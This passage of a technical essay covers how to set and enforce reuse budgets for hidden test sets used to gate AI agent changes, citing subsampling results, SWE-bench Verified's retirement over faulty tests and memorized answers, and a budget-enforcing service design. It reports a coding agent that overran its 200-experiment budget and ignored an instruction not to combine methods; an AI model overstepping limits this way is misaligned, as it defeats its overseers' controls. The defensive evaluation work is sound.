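Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proves that random subsampling helps protect a reused test set, even without added noise. Suppose each of T questions has only two possible answers and is answered using a random subsample of w data points. To keep the answers representative of the population, the pool needs on the order of w√T points, whereas using a new batch for every question takes wT. For 100 questions, that is about 10w points instead of 100w, ignoring constants. Earlier hardness results imply that the dependence on T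 can't be improved in general.

Subsampling protects the test set by limiting how much each answer reveals. Blanc bounds the information in a two-way answer by 4w/n, where w is the size of the subsample and n is the size of the pool. For a gate, this bound improves on counting each verdict as one bit only if the subsample is smaller than about a sixth of the pool.

Such small subsamples are a poor choice for a gate that reveals only its decisions. Over ten decisions, the smallest improvement a fresh block of 1,000 tasks can detect is 3.3 points, and a subsample of 1,000 can do no better. Reusing the whole pool with the full correction can detect an improvement of 1.4 points. Subsampling makes more sense when running the tasks is expensive, because each decision needs 1,000 runs of each version instead of 10,000.

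### A final set opened once

A developer can set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks and use them once, at the end, to compare the final version with the original. Kaggle similarly bases its final rankings on separate data. This leaves 8,000 tasks for the accept-or-reject decisions, which raises the smallest detectable improvement over ten decisions from 1.4 to 1.6 points.

After many accepted changes, the final version may differ from the original on 30% of tasks. The estimate of the total improvement then has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. This is precise enough to tell whether a claimed 10-point gain is mostly real, but not which accepted change was a mistake.

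If the developer sees a disappointing result, revises the agent and tests it on the final set again, the set is no longer fresh. Software can prevent this by recording the first use and refusing a second.

### Charging for the data that adaptivity uses up

When several teams share a test set, one team's adaptive search can wear it out for everyone. Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *The Everlasting Database*, propose making whoever causes the damage pay for the new data. Their server answers questions about population averages and works like this:

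1. It holds two datasets of equal size and computes the answer to each question on both.
2. If the two answers roughly agree, it returns one of them with a little noise and charges a low price. The price of the i-th question falls in proportion to 1/i.
3. If they disagree, the question has almost certainly overfitted the data. The server charges the user who asked it whatever is still needed to buy two new datasets, each three times as large as the old ones.
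4. It releases the old data for anyone to train on, then answers the question with the new data. Each new pair of datasets gets half of the previous pair's share of the error budget.

The server also replaces the data after a planned maximum number of questions, but by then the low prices have paid for the replacement. It doesn't need to identify which users are adaptive. A user whose M questions don't depend on earlier answers pays an amount that grows like log M. A user who adapts to their own earlier answers, but not to anyone else's, pays at most about √M, ignoring logarithmic factors.

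One adaptive question can be very expensive because the high price grows with the size of the dataset. *The Everlasting Database* also describes a variant that caps the price of each question, but everyone's total cost then rises exponentially.

The constants in the proof make the scheme impractical for a single team. To be accurate to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the server must start with about 73,000 tasks. The first question requires as many as 38,400 more, although the thousandth requires only 38. The scheme could still make sense for a large public service with thousands of users.

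A team can still use the underlying idea by adding new tasks to its hidden set as decisions accumulate. Suppose the team in the running example wants to detect a 2-point improvement and splits its error budget equally between the first ten decisions and the next ten. It needs about 5,300 tasks for the first ten, then needs to expand the set to about 8,800 for the next ten. That adds about 350 tasks per decision, whereas a separate block for each of those last ten decisions would take about 3,000.

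The proof of the REUSE rule still works with such additions if the schedule depends only on the decision history. Any hypothetical history then fixes both the candidates and the size of the test set, and the new tasks are as independent of the candidates as the old ones.

### When to replace the set

The simplest reason to replace a test set is that it has reached the limit on decisions or acceptances set at the start. A developer who extends the limit after seeing the verdicts loses the original guarantee.

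The test set can also stop being useful before it reaches the limit. If the smallest detectable improvement is 3.8 points and the best edits gain about 2 points on the development set, the gate will reject nearly everything. The developer can check this without looking at a hidden score. Combining several edits into one candidate may produce a gain large enough to detect. If it doesn't, the next test set has to be larger.

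A third reason to replace the test set is a gap between the improvement measured on it and the improvement measured on an audit sample, a small set of new tasks from the same population. The developer runs the original and current versions on the audit sample to measure the second improvement. Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because the new tasks may be harder.

A small audit can detect only large gaps. If the two versions differ on 30% of tasks, an audit of 500 tasks can show a gap of nearly 5 points by chance, even when the reused set has 10,000. With 2,000 audit tasks, the chance gap can be about 2.6 points. Either audit would have missed the greedy gate's optimism gap of 0.43 points in the Covertype trial, so a clean audit is weak evidence that the reused set is still sound. A large gap is a good reason to replace the set, even if its reuse budget isn't used up.

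If the developer suspects leakage, they should immediately stop using the affected tasks in the gate. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that each call to a company's API during testing sends the company the full task. The company could log the tasks and train later models on them, so hidden tasks can leak even if the developer has never read one.

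Finally, the task population may change. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists new knowledge and changing user needs among the reasons fixed tests become obsolete, and describes benchmarks that continually refresh or transform their items. Continually refreshing a benchmark is convenient for tracking progress, but transformed tasks may not be fresh. If a candidate contains a stored solution to the original task, that solution may still work after the names and numbers change.

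### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model reads a bug report and changes the code, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and filtered out the faulty ones. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

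One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

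The other reason was leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's ID number.

The two faults made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could have had an effect as large as that rise, though this doesn't prove that the progress came from memory.

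A task that nobody can pass without having seen the answer does little harm in a gate, because the candidate and incumbent both fail it and the sign test ignores ties. But if the candidate runs on a newer model that has memorized the answer, it gets an undeserved win. Thirty-one such wins out of 500 tasks would be enough to pass almost any gate.

Limiting the number of decisions would not have fixed SWE-bench Verified. Its problems and fixes were public, so a model could learn them in training and score higher the first time anyone tested it. The faulty tests were also there from the start. Developers may have adapted to published scores over the 18 months as well, but OpenAI's audit didn't measure this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

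OpenAI recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of leakage. It also suggests writing new tasks privately, password-protecting any published files, and including canary strings, unique markers that help developers filter the files out of training data. A gate would also benefit from having engineers check, before the set goes into use, the tasks that every version fails.

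### What carries over to a new set

When the test set is replaced, the developer can keep the incumbent and everything learned so far, as long as nobody has tuned the incumbent on the new tasks. The old tasks can join the development set unless they have to stay secret for another reason. The count of possible histories starts again because no verdict on the new tasks has influenced a candidate yet.

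If the 5% error budget is meant to cover the whole project, successive test sets have to share it. If the number of sets isn't known in advance, the r-th set can get a share proportional to 1/r², a schedule that *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) suggests for repeated calibrations. The first set then gets about 61% of the budget and the second about 15%.

Dubey and Huo study question-answering services that operators repeatedly upgrade. Their protocol selects the new version before drawing fresh data to calibrate it, and it counts every attempt against the budget, including those the operator discards. A gate should count discarded attempts too, because a developer who keeps drawing new test sets until one produces the desired result is making a hidden selection.

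Old scores should not carry over. In one of Dubey and Huo's experiments, a service returned a set of possible answers that was supposed to omit the correct one at most 10% of the time. When the operator switched to a weaker model but kept a threshold based on the old model's scores, the set omitted the correct answer 15.4% of the time. With a threshold based on fresh data for the new model, the rate was 8.9%.

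Keeping the incumbent's old score after replacing the test set causes a similar error. Suppose the incumbent truly passes 68% of tasks but scored 70% on the old set, partly because the gate selected it using that set. A candidate that truly passes 69% and scores 69% on the new set would appear worse. The error could be much larger if the new tasks are harder, as they were when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set. Running the incumbent and the candidate on the new tasks avoids both problems, and the sign test needs those paired results anyway.

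## How can a reuse budget be set and enforced automatically?

Software can enforce a reuse budget if developers never handle the hidden tasks. They submit candidates to a separate service that holds the tasks, scores each candidate, returns a verdict and stops when the budget runs out. The design below combines parts that researchers have proposed or built separately. Its figures for the running example are new calculations, not published results.

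### Setting the limits

The developer makes five choices before the first submission:

- Δ, the smallest gain worth having
- α, the tolerated probability of any false acceptance during the run
- d, the share of tasks on which two versions will probably differ
- T, the maximum number of rounds
- A, the maximum number of acceptances

Together these determine how many tasks the test set needs. If the set already exists, the developer can work backwards from its size to T and A.

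The REUSE rule leaves the length of the run open. With T and A fixed, a simpler rule will do. Treat each acceptance as the start of a new stage, and give each of the A stages an equal share of the error budget. If the developer sees only decisions, a comparison after p acceptances depends only on which p rounds ended in acceptance and which round is being judged now. There are C(T, p + 1) ways to choose those rounds, so each comparison gets an error allowance of

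δ = α / (A · C(T, p + 1)).

The allowances for all possible comparisons add up to α, so the union bound keeps the run-wide error at or below α.

The strictest allowance determines the size of the test set:

n = 2d · ln(1/δ) / Δ².

Suppose the developer wants to detect 3-point gains, expects versions to differ on 10% of tasks, and tolerates a 5% run-wide error. The test set then lasts this long:

| Cap on acceptances | 2,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks |
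|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405 rounds | about 36,000 rounds |
| 2 | 20 rounds | 191 rounds |
| 3 | 10 rounds | 42 rounds |

With a cap of one, 2,000 tasks last for hundreds of failed attempts, but the first success uses them up. The example below uses ten rounds and three acceptances, which gives these requirements:

| Acceptances so far | Error allowance | Wins needed if 200 tasks differ | Net gain needed |
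|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167% | 122 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 0.037% | 125 | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 0.014% | 127 | 2.7 points |

A candidate that is truly 3 points better has only about a 70% chance of reaching 127 wins, so a developer who wants better odds needs a larger test set. Detecting a 2-point gain over the same ten rounds would take about 4,400 tasks, and detecting a 1-point gain would take about 17,800.

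The expected disagreement is a guess, but comparing a few past versions on the development set gives a reasonable estimate. A wrong guess can make the gate miss good candidates but not accept more bad ones. If versions turn out to differ on 20% of tasks, the smallest detectable improvement in the last stage rises from 3.0 to 4.2 points, while the limit on false acceptances stays at 5%.

### What the service does

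In the pseudocode, a fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file.

```
BEFORE THE RUN
  T = 10, A = 3, alpha = 0.05
  for p = 0, 1, ..., A - 1:
      allowance[p] = alpha / (A * C(T, p + 1))
  used = 0, accepted = 0
  save the limits, the allowances, the starting incumbent, and
      fingerprints of the test set and the scoring code

WHEN A CANDIDATE ARRIVES
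  finish any earlier submission first
  if used = T or accepted = A:
      return "closed"
  freeze a copy of the candidate
  used = used + 1
  save used and the fingerprints of candidate and incumbent
  run candidate and incumbent on every hidden task
  wins   = number of tasks that only the candidate passes
  losses = number of tasks that only the incumbent passes
  p_value = P(Bin(wins + losses, 1/2) >= wins)
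  if p_value <= allowance[accepted]:
      verdict = "accept"
      incumbent = frozen copy of the candidate
      accepted = accepted + 1
  else:
      verdict = "reject"
  save verdict, incumbent and accepted in a single step
  return verdict

AFTER A CRASH
  reload used, accepted and incumbent
  for any submission without a saved verdict:
      save and return "reject"
```

The service deducts the round from the budget before it runs any tasks. If it did this afterwards, somebody could stop the program when a result looked bad and try again without using up any of the budget.

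If a version crashes or times out on a single task, the service counts that task as a failure. If the whole run crashes, the developer receives an ordinary rejection, because a message such as "crashed" could reveal something about the hidden tasks, one of which may have caused the crash.

After a test of 2,000 hidden tasks, an agent that keeps notes between tasks may have notes on many of them. The service should therefore delete everything the candidate wrote during the test and install the copy it froze beforehand.

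### Five rounds of the running example

The service sees everything in this table, but the developer sees only the last column:

| Round | Wins and losses | Chance under a fair coin | Allowance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 and 87 | 3.84% | 0.167% | reject |
| 2 | 124 and 76 | 0.042% | 0.167% | accept |
| 3 | 124 and 76 | 0.042% | 0.037% | reject |
| 4 | crash during scoring | none | 0.037% | reject |
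| 5 | 31 and 9 | 0.034% | 0.037% | accept |

The first candidate would have passed a single 5% test, but it falls well short of what a ten-round run requires. The candidates in rounds 2 and 3 have identical results, but only the round 2 candidate passes, because accepting it makes the gate stricter for round 3.

The candidate in round 5 passes with a net gain of only 22 tasks, or 1.1 points, because it differs from the incumbent on just 40 tasks and wins most of them. The developer planned for a 3-point gain, but the plan only ensures that the gate can usually detect gains of that size when versions differ on 10% of tasks. The gate will accept a smaller gain if the evidence is strong enough. A developer who considers a 1-point gain too small to be worthwhile can check the size of the gain on the development set before submitting.

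Five rounds and one acceptance now remain. If the gate accepts a candidate in round 6, the set closes with four rounds unused, and the developer has to replace it.

### How ease.ml/ci calculates test-set sizes

Programmers have long used continuous integration, in which software automatically tests every change they submit (a "commit"). *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) adapts this practice to machine learning models. The user writes a short script with a condition, such as "the new model is at least 2 points more accurate than the old one". The script also sets an error tolerance, a required reliability and the number of commits to test. The system calculates how many labelled examples it needs, then tests each commit and counts the tests. When the count reaches the limit, the system alerts the user, for instance by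 email, that a new test set is needed, and the user can give the old one to the developers.

For a condition on a single accuracy, the system needs ln(1/δ′)/(2ε²) examples, where ε is the error tolerance and δ′ is the error probability allowed for one test. If δ is the error probability for the whole series of H commits, δ′ depends on what the developer learns:

| Mode | What the developer learns | δ′ | Examples needed |
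|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing, because the results go to somebody else | δ/H | 2,536 |
| firstChange | each verdict up to the first pass, which retires the set | δ/H | 2,536 |
| full | every verdict | δ/2ᴴ | 6,279 |

The last column is for 32 commits, a tolerance of 5 points and a reliability of 99.99%. By the same formula, a separate test set for each commit would take about 81,000 examples in total. The firstChange mode needs no more examples than giving no feedback, for the same reason that the Generic Holdout can test many proposals before its first acceptance.

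The full mode needs many more labeled examples when the user wants more precision. With a tolerance of 1 point, it needs about 157,000 to estimate a single accuracy and 642,000 to compare two models. If the two models differ on at most 10% of their predictions, a sharper inequality reduces the second figure to 67,000. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many of their users, since two to four engineers can label that many simple examples in a day.

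They also point out that only the examples on which the models disagree need labels, which they put at 2,188 per commit. That figure allows for only one test. With the full-feedback correction for 32 commits, the same formula gives about 6,800.

As a demonstration, they replayed eight successive versions of an emotion classifier from a competition with 5,509 test examples. The last version was the best on the development data, but under all three conditions they tried, the system kept the previous version, which did better on the test data. The demonstration doesn't show how well the system works when developers adapt to its feedback, because the team had built all eight versions without feedback from the test set.

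A related system, ease.ml/meter, reports how far a developer has overfitted the validation data they can read (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019, *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*). It encrypts the hidden test set so that only its labelers can open it, and assumes that they never discuss it with the developers. It answers each submission with a level of overfitting. With five levels, ten submissions can produce 5¹⁰ histories of answers, or nearly ten million, compared with 1,024 for accept-or-reject verdicts. For ten steps, a tolerance of 1 point and 99% confidence, the system needs 108,000 labels, while a separate test set for each step would require 380,000 in total.

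### Making the count hard to undo

A counter is only useful if nobody can reset it, whether by accident or on purpose. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research loop in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code decides whether they work. The code writes an irreversible receipt to disk before it opens the final holdout, so the holdout counts as used even if the code crashes immediately afterwards. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one. If anyone edits, deletes or reorders an entry, the hashes no longer match and the campaign stops.

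One of the model's rules, for selling a type of option on Mondays and Tuesdays, had a Sharpe ratio (average profit relative to its variability) of 2.94 on the data used to find it and 3.34 on validation data. The system tested the rule once on the holdout, where the ratio fell to 0.26, and rejected it. Selecting a lucky rule may not explain the whole drop, since the holdout had only 72 trades and the market may have changed.

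In the same campaign, the rule's exact specification was missing when it was time to open the holdout, because the software had saved it to a temporary location. Zhang reconstructed it and confirmed that it reproduced the earlier results before opening the holdout. The software now saves the specification with the log, as the service above does with its limits and fingerprints.

Going back to an older version should not restore any budget either. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, numbers every test with one global counter that no rejection, rollback or change of strategy can reset. Replacing the fixed reference version that guards against gradual decline also uses a number from this counter. Test number j gets a share of the error budget proportional to 1/j², so the tenth test gets a hundredth of the first test's share.

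Hubis and colleagues do the opposite and require fewer labels when the developer goes back. In one of their examples, allowing three reversals in ten steps reduces the required labels from 100,000 to 76,000. The calculation treats later submissions as if the developer had forgotten the result that led them to go back. People rarely forget such results, and an agent that reads its own log won't, so Lonkar's rule is safer.

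Lonkar's scheme is less useful as a guide to test-set size because it uses new tasks for every candidate. With three scores and a 10-point margin, it needs about 85,000 observations per score for the first test and 158,000 for the tenth. Four-fifths of these observations go to checking the automatic scorer against a trusted one. Lonkar has tried the scheme only in simulations, not on a real agent.

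The shares of the error budget must also add up to no more than the whole. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), each round produces a certificate that records the decision and how much of a fixed error budget it spent. Once the budget is gone, the system keeps its current version. The k-th test gets a share proportional to 1/(k · ln²(k + 1)), and the system must divide these terms by about 3.39 to make the shares add up to exactly the whole budget. Sengupta warns that the obvious divisor, 2, overspends by 69%, which would turn a 5% limit into 8.5%. A service can catch this mistake by adding up all the possible shares before it accepts its first candidate.

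The certificates have had little practical testing. Sengupta left the gate for changes to the agent's harness out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, and says its safety is unproven when the agent proposes its own changes.

#### A budget that the agent can exceed

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) describes a coding agent that searched for better ways to combine economists' growth forecasts, with a budget of about 200 experiments per run. The prompt included the number of experiments remaining, and a script counted the rows in the log and blocked new sessions after 200. Nothing stopped a session that was already running, so the limit there depended on the agent following the prompt. The three runs ended after 232, 228 and 201 experiments.

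An overrun of this size would moderately weaken a gate's error guarantee. If a gate is budgeted for 200 rounds and three acceptances but runs 232 rounds with the same allowances, the guaranteed limit on its run-wide error rises from 5% to about 6.8%. The effect would be worse if the agent could choose when to stop, because it could continue until something passed.

The agent also strayed from its task, which was to tune one particular method. Its instructions included "Do not try to combine with other methods", but in one run it switched to a different, ranking-based method, and in another it blended in a second method. This was partly because the instructions also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Shin concludes that written instructions don't constrain an agent the way code does.

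The study's final check was much stricter. Shin assembled the holdout data only after the search ended and scored each final method on it once. During the search, all three methods beat a simple average of the forecasts by 14% to 49%. On the holdout, two still beat the average, but the third did 9% worse than it.

### Uses that the counter misses

A counter inside the service records only what passes through the service. The hidden tasks can influence candidates in other ways, and the operator has to block these or count them against the reuse budget.

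#### Parallel branches and shared test sets

Suppose two teams each want ten rounds and three acceptances on the same 2,000 tasks. If each team gets its own counter and the full 5% error budget, the probability of at least one false acceptance across the two teams can reach 10%. Halving each team's error budget brings that limit back to 5%, as long as neither team learns anything from the other's verdicts. In the last stage, a candidate then needs 128 wins out of 200 instead of 127.

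If the teams share what they learn, they count as one developer with 20 rounds and six acceptances, so the last stage requires 136 wins, a net gain of 3.6 points instead of 2.8.

Hubis and colleagues likewise find that two developers who don't communicate need fewer labels than one developer who takes as many steps as the two combined. But they apply this saving to a case where the second developer starts from a version made by the first. That version already reflects feedback the first developer received, so by the counting argument the saving isn't safe. It would be safe if both developers started from a version made before either received any feedback.

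Teams in one company are rarely that isolated. They read each other's code changes and can see which version is in use. The service should therefore use one counter for the whole test set, across all branches, and allow separate counters only where the operator can keep the teams apart.

#### Repeated runs of a noisy candidate

Many agents give different results each time they run, so a developer may resubmit a rejected candidate in the hope of a luckier run. The service can count each resubmission as another round against the budget. Ten submissions of a worthless candidate, at an allowance of 0.167% each, have at most a 1.67% chance of producing an acceptance.

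Zhang's system blocks near-copies of earlier proposals before they use up a trial. A gate can safely do the same if its check uses only the candidates themselves, not the hidden results.

Retries within a single submission are more dangerous. Suppose the candidate is identical to the incumbent, and both pass 200 of the 2,000 tasks only half the time. If the candidate gets a second attempt at every task it fails and the incumbent gets none, the candidate will on average win 75 of those 200 tasks and lose 25. The chance of getting at least 75 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is less than one in a million, so the gate would almost certainly accept the candidate even though it is no better.

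The developer should therefore set the same number of attempts for both versions before the run. The service should also choose the random seeds itself after freezing the candidate. Otherwise, a developer could test many seeds elsewhere and submit the one that happened to score best.

#### Failures, logs and error messages

The service has to withhold task-by-task results from the hidden test set, because they reveal too much for any reasonable deduction from the reuse budget to cover. When engineers want to see why a candidate failed, the service has to send them to the development set instead.

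If somebody has already read some of the failures, removing only those tasks would bias the test. Suppose an engineer reads the 87 tasks that the first candidate in the example broke, and the operator removes them from the test set. The same candidate now has 113 wins and no losses. The operator should retire the whole set, or at least choose at random which tasks to reveal before running any candidate on them.

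Short messages can also raise the threshold for acceptance. If the service sometimes returns "timed out" instead of "reject", each round has three possible results. With ten rounds and three acceptances, the number of possible comparisons in the last stage rises from 120 to 7,423, and a candidate needs 133 wins out of 200 instead of 127. An operator can decide that the extra message is worth the higher threshold, but has to include it in the plan before the run.

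Running times and the bill for language model calls also depend on the hidden tasks, so the service can return its verdicts at a fixed time, such as the next morning, and keep its logs and bills away from developers until the set is retired. Capable agents may also reach data that was meant to be isolated, so the service should run on machines and accounts they can't control.

#### Test sets with tasks in common

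A company may use some of the same tasks in its gate, a weekly progress report and a release test. If each has its own counter, no counter shows the total number of times developers have received results on the shared tasks. The weekly report probably erodes the tasks' validity the most, because it publishes scores.

The simplest solution is to keep the sets separate and search for near copies before the run. If the sets have to overlap, they should share one counter, which deducts from the budget according to the most detailed feedback any of them gives.

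Replacing only part of a test set creates the same problem. The worthless candidate that merges five lucky edits passes a 5% test about half the time on the old tasks. If the operator replaces a random half of the tasks, the candidate still passes about one time in five. The counter can therefore reset only when all the tasks are new.

Tasks within one set can also be related. Lonkar points out that several test cases from one user's session may succeed or fail together, so they aren't independent. If the 2,000 tasks came from 400 sessions, the sign test could treat each session as one unit and count a win when the candidate passes more of that session's tasks than the incumbent does. Because the test would then compare sessions won with sessions lost, the developer has to choose this measure before the run and plan for 400 units instead of 2,000.
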